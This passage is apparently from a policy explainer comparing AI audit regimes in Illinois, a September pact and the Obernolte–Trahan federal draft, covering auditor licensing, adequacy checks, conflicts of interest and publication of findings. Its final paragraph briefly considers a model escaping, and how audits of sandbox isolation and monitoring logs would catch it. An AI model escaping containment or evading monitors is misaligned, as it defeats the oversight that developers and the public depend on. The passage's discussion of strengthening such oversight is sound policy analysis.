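Audits address two problems because they examine domestic developers and put some of the work outside the control of officials who might want a particular answer. Illinois, the September pact and the Obernolte–Trahan draft all include audits, but their versions differ greatly.

Under the pact, a company chooses an auditor and its own board reads the report. Under the federal draft, the auditor would need a licence from the testing centre, and the company would have to give the auditor enough access to internal material. The auditor would check whether the company followed its safety framework and whether the framework was adequate, and would report to the centre, according to a summary of the bill quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Tech Times reports that the audits would happen twice a year.

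The check on adequacy matters because an auditor who looked only at compliance would have to approve a company that perfectly followed a bad framework. But Transformer points out that the draft would not require developers to follow their auditors' recommendations. A company could receive a damning report and still release the model, unless it had broken another rule.

Auditors may also depend on the companies they judge. An audit firm that earns most of its income from a handful of AI developers has reason to avoid offending them, and licensing only partly solves this. The centre could withdraw the licence of a firm that approves everything, but a White House with influence over the centre could use the same power against a firm that finds too many problems.

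Sending reports only to the centre would also keep the auditors' findings from the public. The draft would make developers publish their frameworks, so outsiders could read a company's promises but not learn whether an auditor thought it had kept them. Publishing each auditor's overall conclusion would give them that information while revealing little to an attacker.

Private auditors could check much of the work on loss of control without access to state secrets. They could find out whether a company's test environments are isolated from the internet, whether staff read the monitoring logs, and how quickly anyone would notice if a model escaped. An auditor could have tested OpenAI's alarms before the break-in at Hugging Face. For biological and nuclear weapons, auditors would still need help from people with security clearances to judge whether a developer's tests were any good.
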